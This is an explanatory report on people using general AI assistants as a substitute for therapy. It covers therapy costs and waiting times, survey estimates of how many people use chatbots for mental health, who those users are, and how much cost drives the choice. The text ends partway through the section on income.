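# General chatbots used in place of therapy because of cost: who does it, how they fare, and what the law asks of the makers

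## What does it mean to use a general chatbot in place of therapy?

A general assistant is a chatbot that its maker offers for any purpose. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use these products to draft emails, fix code and plan holidays, and many also tell them what they might otherwise tell a psychologist, such as that they cannot sleep, that a marriage is ending or that they see no point in going on. No maker designed its general assistant as a treatment, but Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* that these products have become a mental health service in practice. Whether that is good for users depends a great deal on what care they would otherwise get, and price is one reason they may get none.

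### Two kinds of chatbot

A therapy chatbot, unlike a general assistant, is built to deliver a psychological treatment or structured mental health support. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. In the 2010s, apps such as Woebot and Wysa led users through exercises that people had written in advance. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), general assistants have largely displaced these apps since 2022. The assistants run on large language models, programs that compose each reply afresh from patterns in vast amounts of text.

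A clinician can read every line of a scripted app before release, which is impossible with a language model. But newer therapy chatbots run on language models too, so the technology alone no longer separates them from general chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatMind, with ChatGPT. ChatMind followed a method called solution-focused brief therapy, first drawing out the user's problem and expectations and then steering the conversation toward a small next step. It also had a detector for crisis language that redirected users to national helplines. The ChatGPT group downloaded the ordinary app and was told to talk to it about whatever was bothering them. For that group's safety, the researchers relied on OpenAI's built-in safeguards.

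Therapy chatbots differ from general assistants in purpose, structure, testing and what their makers claim for them. Those claims matter a good deal in medical device law. Results for therapy chatbots do not carry over to general assistants, and they need careful reading even as evidence about therapy chatbots. Vecchione and colleagues note that employees of the companies concerned did all or most of the work in several of the early favorable studies.

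### What a course of therapy is, and what it costs

Psychotherapy is treatment through scheduled conversation with a trained professional. The therapist usually begins by taking a history and judging how much danger the person is in. The two then agree on aims and work toward them, often weekly, using a recognized method such as cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep their distress going. A standard session lasts 50 to 55 minutes. *Psychotherapy Trends in the United States* (2025) reports, based on household surveys, that the average American psychotherapy patient made 11.8 visits in 2021, up from 9.8 in 2018. These yearly averages include both short and long treatments.

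The professionals who may provide therapy in the United States include psychologists, clinical social workers, professional counselors, marriage and family therapists, and psychiatrists, who are physicians and can also prescribe drugs. Silva Gordon, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mental Health Service Use Among People with Employer-Sponsored Insurance* that counselors accounted for 28% of mental health claims in 2022, social workers for 20%, and psychologists and psychiatrists for about 14% each. All these professionals need a license, which a licensing board can take away.

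The largest source on the price of therapy without insurance is *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US* (Zhu, Huntington and colleagues, 2024). It draws on the listings of 175,083 therapists in a national online directory, collected in late 2023, and reports an average cash price of $143.26 a session. The true figure may well be higher, since therapists with full practices don't need to advertise and more than a third of the listings gave no price. Fierce Healthcare's *Most mental health practitioners satisfied with work, financially stable, SimplePractice finds* gives a similar average, $139.75, from the records of a firm that sells software to therapists.

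Patients with insurance sometimes still have to pay the cash price. About a third of the therapists in the directory accepted no insurance, and in Washington, D.C., most accepted none. Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, paid roughly 40% less per session than cash patients did, which gives therapists a reason to turn its members away.

Patients who find a therapist in their insurer's network pay far less. In 2021, the patient's average share of a 60-minute visit was $22.71 in-network and $52.87 out-of-network, according to *Access across America* (Davenport, Darby and colleagues, 2023). The out-of-network figure omits anything the therapist billed beyond what the insurer allowed. Silva Gordon and colleagues found that people with employer insurance who used therapy in 2022 made 13 visits and paid $395 themselves, on average, that year. But patients can owe more than these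 averages until they meet their deductible, the sum they must spend each year before the insurer starts to contribute. Until then, they can owe the full negotiated price, which averaged $125 for an hour.

Suppose, then, that a person wants twelve weekly sessions, close to the national average, and compares them with three months of a general assistant.

| Option | Price to the user | Twelve weeks |
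|---|---|---|
| Therapist, cash | $143.26 a session (Zhu and colleagues) | $1,719 |
| Therapist, out-of-network | $52.87 a session (Davenport and colleagues) | $634 |
| Therapist, in-network | $22.71 a session (Davenport and colleagues) | $273 |
| General assistant, paid plan | $20 a month (Vecchione and colleagues) | $60 |
| General assistant, free plan | nothing | nothing |

The prices come from different years, so these comparisons are rough. The cash price of therapy is almost 29 times the price of the paid chatbot. The in-network price is between four and five times as high, a difference of $213 over three months, but someone who keeps the chatbot subscription for a full year spends $240, nearly the price of the insured course of therapy. The financial case for the chatbot is therefore very strong for people without usable insurance and fairly modest for people who have it. Many users,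 though, pay nothing extra because they already have the assistant for other things. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters later, often without noticing.

Patients may also have to wait for therapy, and the American evidence on waiting times conflicts. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioral health services, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of practitioners were taking no new patients. In the software firm's survey, 80% of clinicians were taking new clients and more than 60% had an opening within a week. Perhaps both sets of figures are accurate but describe different therapists. An opening with a therapist who charges $140 in cash is little use to a patient who needs one in their insurance network.

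England's public program for anxiety and depression, NHS Talking Therapies, is free to patients, so it shows what happens when price is not a barrier. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) records 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026. About 1.17 million referrals led to a first session, and 674,683 reached the end of a course, which averaged 8.6 sessions. These are totals for the year and do not track a single group of patients. Of those who finished, 89.1% had started within six weeks, against a target of 75%.

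The wait for a first appointment with NHS Talking Therapies is often short. *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament by a junior health minister, Ahmed (2026), gave the average in 2024–25 as 21.5 days. But the official measure makes the service look faster than it is. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors* (2026), it covers only the wait until the first attended appointment and counts only people who completed treatment, so it leaves out anyone who gave up while waiting. The same publication advises against relying on its figure for the gap between later appointments, because of a fault in the data. At the end of 2025, 118,988 referrals were still waiting for a first appointment.

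People with more serious conditions need other services and wait much longer for them. NHS Providers, the membership body for NHS trusts, reports that adults with serious mental illness waited a median of 72 days for a second contact in the three months to February 2026. Children still waiting for a first contact with community services had waited a median of 310 days. Ahmed admitted in April 2026 that waits for psychological therapies were too long.

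### Who goes without treatment

Roughly half of American adults with a mental illness get no treatment in a given year. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, estimated from a survey of more than 60,000 people that 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that 50.9% of them received some form of treatment, leaving about 26.8 million untreated. SAMHSA (2025) put the treated share at 52.1% the year before. Even among adults with a serious mental illness, about a third went untreated in 2025.

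The survey also asked people who felt they needed treatment but did not get it why they went without. Of these, 72.9% thought they should have been able to handle the problem on their own, and 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much. The next most common reasons were lack of time (48.3%), not being ready (47.7%) and not knowing how or where to get help (44.9%). People could give several reasons, so the 61.4% is not the share kept away by cost alone. The figure also leaves out people who never felt they needed treatment.

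A free chatbot addresses nearly every item on that list, including the wish to cope alone, so price is only part of its appeal. A person can use one at two in the morning without an appointment and without admitting to anyone that something is wrong.

Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive even minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

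### Substitution, gap-filling and supplementing

"In place of therapy" can describe quite different situations, depending on what the person would have done had there been no chatbot.

Using a chatbot is substitution when the person would otherwise have seen a professional. For example, a teacher whose insurance lets her see a nearby therapist for $25 a visit might cancel her Thursday appointment because she feels somewhat better after a long conversation with ChatGPT on Tuesday night. For a line cook with no insurance, the same conversation is gap-filling, because he could not have afforded $143 a week for therapy and would otherwise have had no professional care. A student who sees a counselor every other week and uses Claude between sessions to rehearse a hard talk with her father is supplementing.

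In an invented example, three months of therapy would take 6 points off either the teacher's or the cook's score on a depression questionnaire, three months with the chatbot takes off 2, and doing nothing takes off 1, since low moods often lift by themselves. The chatbot leaves the cook 1 point better off than if he had done nothing, but it leaves the teacher 4 points worse off than therapy would have. Both improved by 2 points, so both might truthfully report that the chatbot helped.

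Whether warm reassurance helps also depends on the person's condition. It may be what someone with exam nerves needs, but it can make things worse for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may seek reassurance repeatedly. Vecchione and colleagues draw this risk from theoretical work on general assistants. A therapist is supposed to notice the difference and withhold reassurance when necessary.

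Real cases are harder to sort than the teacher and the cook. One of the 18 Americans in the same study had stopped therapy "because of cost and everything" and used a chatbot afterwards. The order of events suggests substitution, but if the participant would have had to stop anyway for lack of money, the chatbot was filling a gap. Another participant's case is more clearly gap-filling, because they could not afford $200 a session or even the reduced rate offered by BetterHelp, an online therapy company. People also move between categories. A man who talks to Gemini while on an NHS waiting list is filling a gap, but if he turns down his appointment when it comes up and keeps using Gemini instead, that becomes substitution.

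Vecchione and colleagues concluded that, for most of their participants, the chatbot filled gaps rather than replacing existing support. The study is good evidence of how this happens but not of how often, because the researchers recruited only people who already used a chatbot for their mental health at least once a week.

Some would object to using "no care" as the baseline. Refoua and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which better-off people see human therapists and everyone else makes do with automated companionship. This concern matters for deciding what governments should fund, but whether the cook is better off tonight with the chatbot or without it is a separate question.

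### How researchers measure improvement

Most trials in this area rely on short questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. The PHQ-9 has nine questions on symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and, in the last question, thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27, and higher is worse. Clinicians usually read 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate and anything above that as more severe. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and totals from 0 to 21, and a score on either questionnaire is not a diagnosis.

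To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Say that at the end of a trial the chatbot group averages 10 on the PHQ-9, the comparison group averages 12, and the standard deviation is 5. Then

d = (10 − 12) / 5 = −0.4

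The minus sign means only that the chatbot group had fewer symptoms, and many papers drop it. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means the average chatbot user has fewer symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group. That is a real difference, but in this example both groups' average symptom scores still fall in the moderate band.

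Trials also need more people to detect smaller effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5, a simple two-group trial needs about 64 people per group; for a *d* of 0.2, it needs nearly 400 per group. Kuta and colleagues, planning a pilot study, calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect a *d* of 1.24, which is far above the threshold for a "large" effect.

A trial needs a comparison group because people tend to join when they feel at their worst, and many would improve anyway. The usual choice is a waitlist control, a group that gets the treatment only after the trial has ended. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the control group completed questionnaires three weeks apart, agreed not to use any chatbot for psychological help in between, and got access to the therapy app afterwards. This design accounts for changes that come with time, but people who have just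 received something new expect to feel better, and people on a waitlist may put off other steps until their turn comes. Both tendencies make a treatment look more effective than it is. A waitlist control also compares the chatbot only with going untreated, which was the cook's alternative. The teacher's alternative was a therapist, so researchers would have to compare the chatbot with a therapist to learn what she lost by canceling on Thursday.

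## How many people use general assistants for mental health, and who are they?

About one in six American adults asked an AI tool for information or advice about their mental health in the year to early 2026, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organization. This is probably the best available estimate for the United States. Most other surveys have produced figures between one in ten and just over one in two. Habits differ between groups, but much of that spread comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

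Most surveys ask about "AI tools" or "chatbots" without separating general assistants from therapy chatbots, but the answers seem to be mostly about general assistants. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) found that among Belgian students who had used a chatbot for mental health support, 96% had used ChatGPT. Nobody in the study named Woebot or Wysa.

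### American adults

In a KFF poll of 1,343 adults, 16% (give or take 3 points) said they had sought information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year. KFF ran the poll online and by phone between February 24 and March 2, 2026. It used a probability sample, picking addresses and phone numbers at random instead of taking volunteers, and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

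That question covers several uses. Of all adults, 11% had looked up symptoms or a condition, 11% had sought advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. The last group comes closest to using a chatbot as they would a therapist.

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In October 2025, Ueda surveyed 1,805 people aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel whose members are paid to answer questionnaires. Ueda asked them on how many days in a typical week they used generative AI tools or chatbots "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns". About 35% answered one day or more. Two-thirds of them said one or two days, so only about 12% of the whole sample did so on three or more days, including 3% who did so daily.

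Ueda classed 99 people, or 5.5%, as heavy users, meaning they used AI for mental health every day, or for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days. The paper describes this group as regularly spending hours on such conversations. That slightly overstates their use, because the 53 people who used AI daily qualified even if they spent only five minutes at a time.

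The sample was not typical of the country. Seven in ten respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point, perhaps because the invitation announced a survey about seeking help for mental health. The invitation did not mention AI, so it was unlikely to attract AI enthusiasts in particular. Ueda left the results unweighted and warns against treating them as national estimates.

A third survey, Stade and colleagues' *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, falls between the two. It reported that 24% of a sample of US adults, balanced by age, sex and race, used language models for their mental health. The researchers suspected that their respondents took up new technology faster than most people, so they applied a deliberately conservative correction and estimated the national total at 13 to 17 million, or 5% to 6% of the country's roughly 265 million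 adults. KFF's 16% would be about 42 million. KFF asked a broader question, which may explain some of the gap, but both estimates are careful and they still differ about threefold, so neither is reliable to the nearest million.

### Teenagers and young adults

The evidence on young people is better, because one team has surveyed them twice using randomly recruited panels. In February and March 2025, the team asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said they had (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). In November 2025, the team put a similar question to another 1,009 people in the same age range, and 19.2% said yes, which would be about 8 million people nationally (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and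 Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*).

Some of the rise may come from changes in the survey. The second questionnaire added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and stress is common at that age. It also used the term "AI chatbots" instead of generative AI, and the team drew respondents from one panel instead of two.

The share of all young people surveyed who sought such advice at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. Among users, who were a larger group in the second survey, it fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Almost all the growth was therefore in people who sought advice less than monthly. It also seems to have come mainly from the younger ones. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share who had used chatbots this way rose from 22.2% to 24.1%. Subtracting that group from the totals implies that the share roughly doubled among those aged 12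 to 17, from about 8% to about 16%. This split is uncertain, though, because the first survey included only 147 people over 17.

There is no comparable pair of surveys on adults' use of AI for mental health. The closest is a KFF (2026) poll on its use for health information of any kind. In May 2026, 29% of adults used AI for this at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

### People with a diagnosis

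Surveys of people with mental health conditions give higher figures. Sentio, a California program that trains marriage and family therapists, reports that nearly half of people with a mental health condition who use language models turn to them for psychological support. The February 2025 survey covered 499 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a Dutch survey cited by Bernaerts and colleagues, 38% of 771 adults with a current or past mental health condition had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints.

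These people volunteered, and they either diagnosed themselves or reported their own diagnoses. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by surveying every new patient at a university hospital's psychotherapy outpatient unit in Essen, Germany, during routine intake from October 2025 to March 2026. It included only patients to whom a clinician gave a psychiatric diagnosis. Of 1,048 patients, 812 answered the main question, "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?", and 30.1% of them said yes. The question gave ChatGPT as the example and set no time limit.

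The 236 patients who skipped the question could have biased the result if, for example, users were embarrassed to admit it. The team used these patients' age, sex and diagnoses to predict how many were users, and got 29.5%, practically the same share. This is somewhat reassuring, but the prediction can't show whether embarrassment led users to skip the question.

Of the Essen users who reported how often they had used a chatbot for mental health in the past three months, 32% had done so once, 54% weekly or several times a week, and 14% daily. ChatGPT was again the most common choice, and hardly any users named products made for mental health.

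Data from the German hospital suggest that Ueda's figure is too high. In Ueda's general sample of American adults under 50, 35% consulted a chatbot about mental health in a typical week, while only 30% of the hospital's patients, who had a confirmed diagnosis, had *ever* done so. Germans may be slower to adopt the technology, and the patients were older on average than Ueda's respondents, but people in treatment seem unlikely to be less interested in mental health support than the general public.

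### Britain, Canada and Israel

Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, carried out in late October and early November 2025. In the poll, 37% had used AI chatbots for mental health support. Of these users, 66% had gone to general-purpose chatbots and 29% to ones made for mental health, the latter a far larger share than in Essen or Belgium. If the 66% is right, about 24% of the British sample had used a general assistant for this purpose.

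A Canadian survey of 4,666 adults in August 2025 put the figure at only 10%. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. The surveys were only a few months apart, and Britons are surely not nearly four times as likely as Canadians to confide in a chatbot.

In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 adults in Israel who already used generative AI. They report that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping, including 47.0% of those in severe distress. These figures count anyone who had done so at least once, according to Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

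### Why the estimates differ so much

| Survey | Who answered | Who counted as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | US, aged 12 to 21 | Ever sought advice when sad, angry or nervous | 13% |
| KFF | US adults | Sought information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues, late 2025 | US, aged 12 to 21 | As above, with "stressed" added | 19% |
| Stade and colleagues | US adults | Uses language models for mental health | 24% |
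| Hadar Shoval and colleagues | Israeli adults who use AI | Sought emotional support at least once | 29% |
| Diel and colleagues | German psychotherapy outpatients | Ever consulted a chatbot about mental health | 30% |
| Ueda | US panel members aged 18 to 49 | At least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Mental Health UK | UK, aged 16 and over | Used a chatbot for mental health | 37% |
| Sentio | US adults with a condition who use language models | Uses them for psychological support | 49% |

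Sentio's figure is easy to misquote because it is a share only of people who have a mental health condition and already use language models. Bernaerts and colleagues report it as a share of all 499 participants. Anyone who also leaves out the restriction to people with a mental health condition would wrongly conclude that half of Americans use ChatGPT as a therapist.

To turn a share of AI users into a share of adults, multiply it by the proportion of adults who use AI:

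share of adults = share of AI users × proportion of adults who use AI

Bodner and colleagues pooled 19 surveys and estimated that about 27% of AI users use it for mental health. In an earlier KFF poll, Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) found that about two-thirds of American adults had used or interacted with AI. Multiplying the two figures gives about 18% of adults, close to the 16% that KFF measured directly.

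The agreement is partly luck, because "used or interacted with" is a broad definition of an AI user. In KFF's poll of early 2026, 39% of adults actively used AI tools at least several times a week, and with that proportion the estimate falls to about 11%. The 27% average also mixes two denominators, since some of the surveys in the pool, including KFF's, counted everyone they asked and not only AI users.

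The time window also affects the results. Among the young people in the second McBain survey, 19% reported ever using a chatbot this way and 8% reported doing so at least monthly. But the time window makes the gap between KFF and Ueda harder to explain, because Ueda asked about a typical week and KFF about a whole year, so Ueda's figure should be lower. Age explains some of the gap, since Ueda surveyed nobody over 49. Yet combining KFF's two younger age groups gives about 22% for adults under 50 over a year, still below Ueda's 35% in a typical week.

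Wording probably explains part of the remaining difference. Ueda told respondents elsewhere in the questionnaire that "mental health concerns" could mean anything from personal difficulties to a diagnosed condition, so many people might count asking ChatGPT how to handle a rude colleague. Someone who had done this only a few times might also pick "1 day" as the closest option. Bodner and colleagues found no agreed definition of mental health use across the surveys they reviewed. The broadest questions tend to produce the highest figures. When the market research firm Kantar asked more than 10,000 people about use for "emotional or well-being purposes", 54% said yes.

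Differences between the panels probably explain the rest. In Bodner and colleagues' review, the five polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, against 36% for the fourteen that did not or gave no details. Without one outlier, a study of 107 community members in which 47% had used AI for therapy, the verified polls average 12%. Members of paid online panels spend a lot of time at a screen, and Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that 30% to 50% of responses to such surveys may come from bots. Ueda's panel verified accounts and blocked duplicates, and very few respondents rushed through or gave the same answer to everything, so bots are unlikely to explain that survey's result.

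KFF's 16% deserves more weight than the 24% or the 35% as an estimate of the share of American adults who have recently used AI for mental health in some way. The share who use it often is much smaller and less certain.

### What the usage logs show

AI companies can count conversations directly, and the shares they find are much smaller than those in the surveys. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, while practical guidance and writing made up 28% each. Anthropic searched 4.5 million conversations with Claude in 2025 for "affective" ones, which included counseling, companionship and relationship advice. Bodner and colleagues report that it found 131,484, or 2.9%.

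A more recent analysis of Claude, from March and April 2026, found that about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance, a wider category than mental health. Health and wellness, relationships and personal development together made up a little under half of these, or less than 3% of all conversations, and many of the health questions were presumably about physical health.

The share of people who tell surveys they discuss their mental health with a chatbot can be much higher than the share of conversations about it in the logs, because most people who discuss their feelings with ChatGPT also use it for many other things. For example, if 100 users each have 50 conversations a month, and 16 of them talk about their mental health in six conversations each, those conversations make up only 1.9% of the total (96 of 5,000).

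The numbers in this example are invented, and real use is probably more lopsided, with a few people having a great many such conversations and most having one or two a year. A survey that asks about the past year or a whole lifetime counts all the occasional users, but most of them would not appear in a month's logs.

The two methods also categorize uses differently. KFF would count asking for a breathing exercise before a job interview as seeking coping skills, but a company's classifier may well file it under practical guidance. A question about the symptoms of depression may be counted under seeking information. The 1.9% is therefore not evidence that the surveys are wrong, nor a sound estimate of how many people rely on ChatGPT for support.

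### Who the users are

Younger adults use AI for mental health more than older ones. In the KFF poll, 28% of those aged 18 to 29 did so, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and over. Among the Essen clinic's patients, all of whom had a diagnosis, 46% of those under 30 had consulted a chatbot, compared with 16% of those in their fifties and about 10% of those 60 and over. In Ueda's results, however, people in their thirties were somewhat more likely to be weekly users than people in their twenties, and heavy use, if anything, increased with age, though 99 heavy users are too few to be sure.

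KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. It found no such gap for physical health, which suggests that something specific to mental health care leads uninsured people to use chatbots. Price is the most obvious possible reason, but uninsured adults are also younger, and KFF's comparison does not adjust for age. Ueda adjusted for age and other characteristics and found no clear pattern by income.

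In KFF's poll, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health, against 12% of White adults. Ueda also found higher use among Black respondents, as did Stade and colleagues. After Ueda adjusted for age, income, symptoms and other factors, Black respondents had about 2.1 times the odds of White respondents of using AI weekly and 2.8 times the odds of heavy use. Doubling a group's odds would raise its share of users from 25% to 40%, for example, rather than to 50%.

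Among teenagers and young adults, by contrast, McBain and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White respondents in whether they had ever asked for such advice. Among those who had, Black respondents had more than five times the odds of White respondents of doing so monthly. That estimate is based on only 16 Black users, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 21.

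The studies disagree most about sex. In the second youth survey, 25% of females had sought such advice, about twice the odds of males, but the first survey found no significant difference. At the Essen clinic, 34% of women had consulted a chatbot, against 19% of men. Ueda found no difference, while Stade and colleagues found that users were more likely to be male. Diel and colleagues point out that men use chatbots more in general, whereas women in clinical populations may be readier to seek help. Users in a sample full of technology enthusiasts might therefore lean male, and those in a sample of patients might lean female, so a sex difference found in one study may not hold for users elsewhere.

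People with more symptoms use AI more. Ueda found that respondents who scored in the moderate to severe range on a four-question screen for depression and anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of weekly use. In the Israeli study, distress was the main predictor. Hadar Shoval and colleagues also looked at attachment, the way people relate to those close to them. Anxiously attached people used AI more, largely because they were more distressed. People who tend to avoid closeness used it less, even when they were struggling.

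At the Essen clinic, patients with an anxiety disorder had about 1.7 times the odds of other patients of having consulted a chatbot. Depression made no difference. Eating disorders seemed to make a difference, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for these patients being younger.

Suicidal thoughts were associated with heavy use of AI but not with use in general. In Ueda's sample, 18% of respondents had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. They were no more likely than others to use AI weekly once symptoms and other factors were taken into account, but they had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. A single survey cannot show whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first. This evidence suggests that the people who talk to a chatbot the most are more likely than other users to be at risk of suicide, and averages across all users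 will tend to obscure that.

Most users have had some professional care. In Ueda's sample, 43% of people who were seeing a mental health professional used AI weekly for their mental health, as did 39% of those who had seen one in the past and 24% of those who never had. Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely to use AI this way. At the Essen clinic, therapy history made no difference. Between 27% and 32% of patients were users, whether they had never had psychotherapy, had finished it or were still in it.

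Of the 638 weekly users in Ueda's study, 27% were seeing a professional at the time, so they were using the chatbot to supplement that care. Another 20% had never seen a professional, and 53% had seen one in the past but no longer did. Some of this last group had presumably recovered or run out of money before they started using ChatGPT, while others may have left a therapist because they had it.

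## Does cost drive people to chatbots, and do they give up therapists?

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do not give cost as a major reason. In an early 2026 poll, KFF asked adults who had used AI for health information in the past year why they did so. For 19%, a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, while 65% said the same of wanting quick advice. Many wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) or felt more comfortable looking it up in private (36%). Cost was more often a major reason for users with household incomes under $40,000 (32%) and users under 30 (29%). Another 27% of all users called cost a minor reason, according to the trade publication TechTarget, so it played some part for nearly half.

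KFF put this question to everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health, so the 19% who cited cost may include people who only wanted, say, their cholesterol results explained. About half the group had used AI for mental health. The share of those mental health users who cited cost could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the 19% were among them, to about 38%, if all of them were (19 ÷ 0.5). The share is probably above 19%, because uninsured people in the same poll were more likely than insured people to use AI for mental health, but no more likely to use it for physical health. This is an educated guess, because KFF did not publish the split.

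### How the wording changes the answer

Cost looks far more important in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. In June 2026, 22% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. They made up about 65% of the 34% of adults who used chatbots for at least one of the health reasons on Pew's list, a share more than three times KFF's figure.

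KFF asked whether people were unable to afford a provider, while Pew asked whether they used chatbots to get information cheaply. Someone with excellent insurance could say yes to Pew's question. In fact, upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health (48% against 28%), much as they are for other purposes.

A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 distinguished people who could not pay for a doctor's visit from those who did not want to. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days did so because they could not pay for a visit. The share was 32% in households earning under $24,000 and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) adds that 27% did not want to pay for a visit.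 People who cannot pay are using the chatbot when they could not have seen a doctor anyway, but it presumably replaces a visit for some of those who prefer not to pay.

Gallup, KFF and Pew all asked about health in general. Surveys limited to mental health are smaller and weaker, but they also find that cost is one reason among several. Users surveyed in Stade and colleagues' *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* reported trouble getting conventional treatment, particularly because of cost and insurance. They also said they used language models because they were free, convenient and available when needed.

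Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health at least monthly. Ten described professional care as too expensive or otherwise inaccessible. One, a student with a part-time job, had wanted a counselor but "just didn't have the money for it". Another thought his everyday troubles did not require a therapist, and a third distrusted therapists because they kept requiring more paid appointments. The interviews show how cost can lead someone to a chatbot, but they cannot establish how often this happens because the sample was small and recruited through a paid research website.

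People cite fear of being judged about as often as cost. EMARKETER's *Gen Z and millennials turn to AI chatbots* describes a survey by Cognitive FX, a private clinic, of 400 Americans aged 18 to 45 who had used chatbots for mental health. About 35% gave fear of judgment as their reason, 32% cost, 23% long waits and 10% lack of access. These shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one of the four. Convenience does not seem to have been an option, which would inflate the figure for cost.

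Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed Belgian students, 73 of whom had used chatbots for mental health. These students could choose as many reasons for doing so as they liked. Constant availability was chosen by 63%, and 47% said a chatbot was easier to talk to than a real person. Cost mattered to fewer of them, with 19% saying a chatbot was free or cheaper than professional help, compared with 29% who said they already used chatbots for everything.

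| Survey | Users asked about | Cost | Speed or availability | Privacy or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Any health topic | 19% could not afford a provider (major reason) | 65% wanted quick advice (major reason) | 36% preferred to look in private (major reason) |
| Pew Research Center | Any health topic | 65% wanted free or cheap information | 82% wanted information quickly | 53% were uncomfortable talking about it |
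| Raynes and Maese | Any health topic | 14% could not pay for a visit | 16% could not reach a provider | 21% had felt dismissed by a provider |
| EMARKETER | Mental health | 32% | 23% faced long waits | 35% feared judgment |
| Bernaerts and colleagues | Mental health | 19% | 63% | 47% found it easier than a person |

(The Pew figures are converted from shares of all adults to shares of users.)

Britain's public therapy service is free, so it offers a partial test of whether cost drives people to chatbots. In a YouGov survey for Counselling Directory, a listing of private therapists, 20% named cost as a reason people would turn to AI and 22% named immediate access, according to the magazine Happiful. Respondents may have been thinking of private sessions, which are one way around a public waiting list. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK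 with diagnosed conditions such as depression and anxiety. One woman had turned to ChatGPT when she was told to expect a wait of four months or more. Another saw paying as the way to shorten her wait, to about two weeks instead of much longer on the NHS list.

But some people would still prefer a chatbot even if therapy were free and immediate. One man in the same study told ChatGPT things he had kept from his therapist, because he knew ChatGPT would not judge him. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends.

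### Do people with less money use chatbots more?

People's stated reasons for using a chatbot can hide the influence of cost. Suppose a man loses his therapist when his insurance lapses, and months later he opens ChatGPT during a panic attack at two in the morning. Asked why, he would probably say it was available. The survey would count him under "quick advice", even though cost is the reason he had no therapist. So it also makes sense to check whether people who face higher costs use chatbots more, whatever reasons they give.

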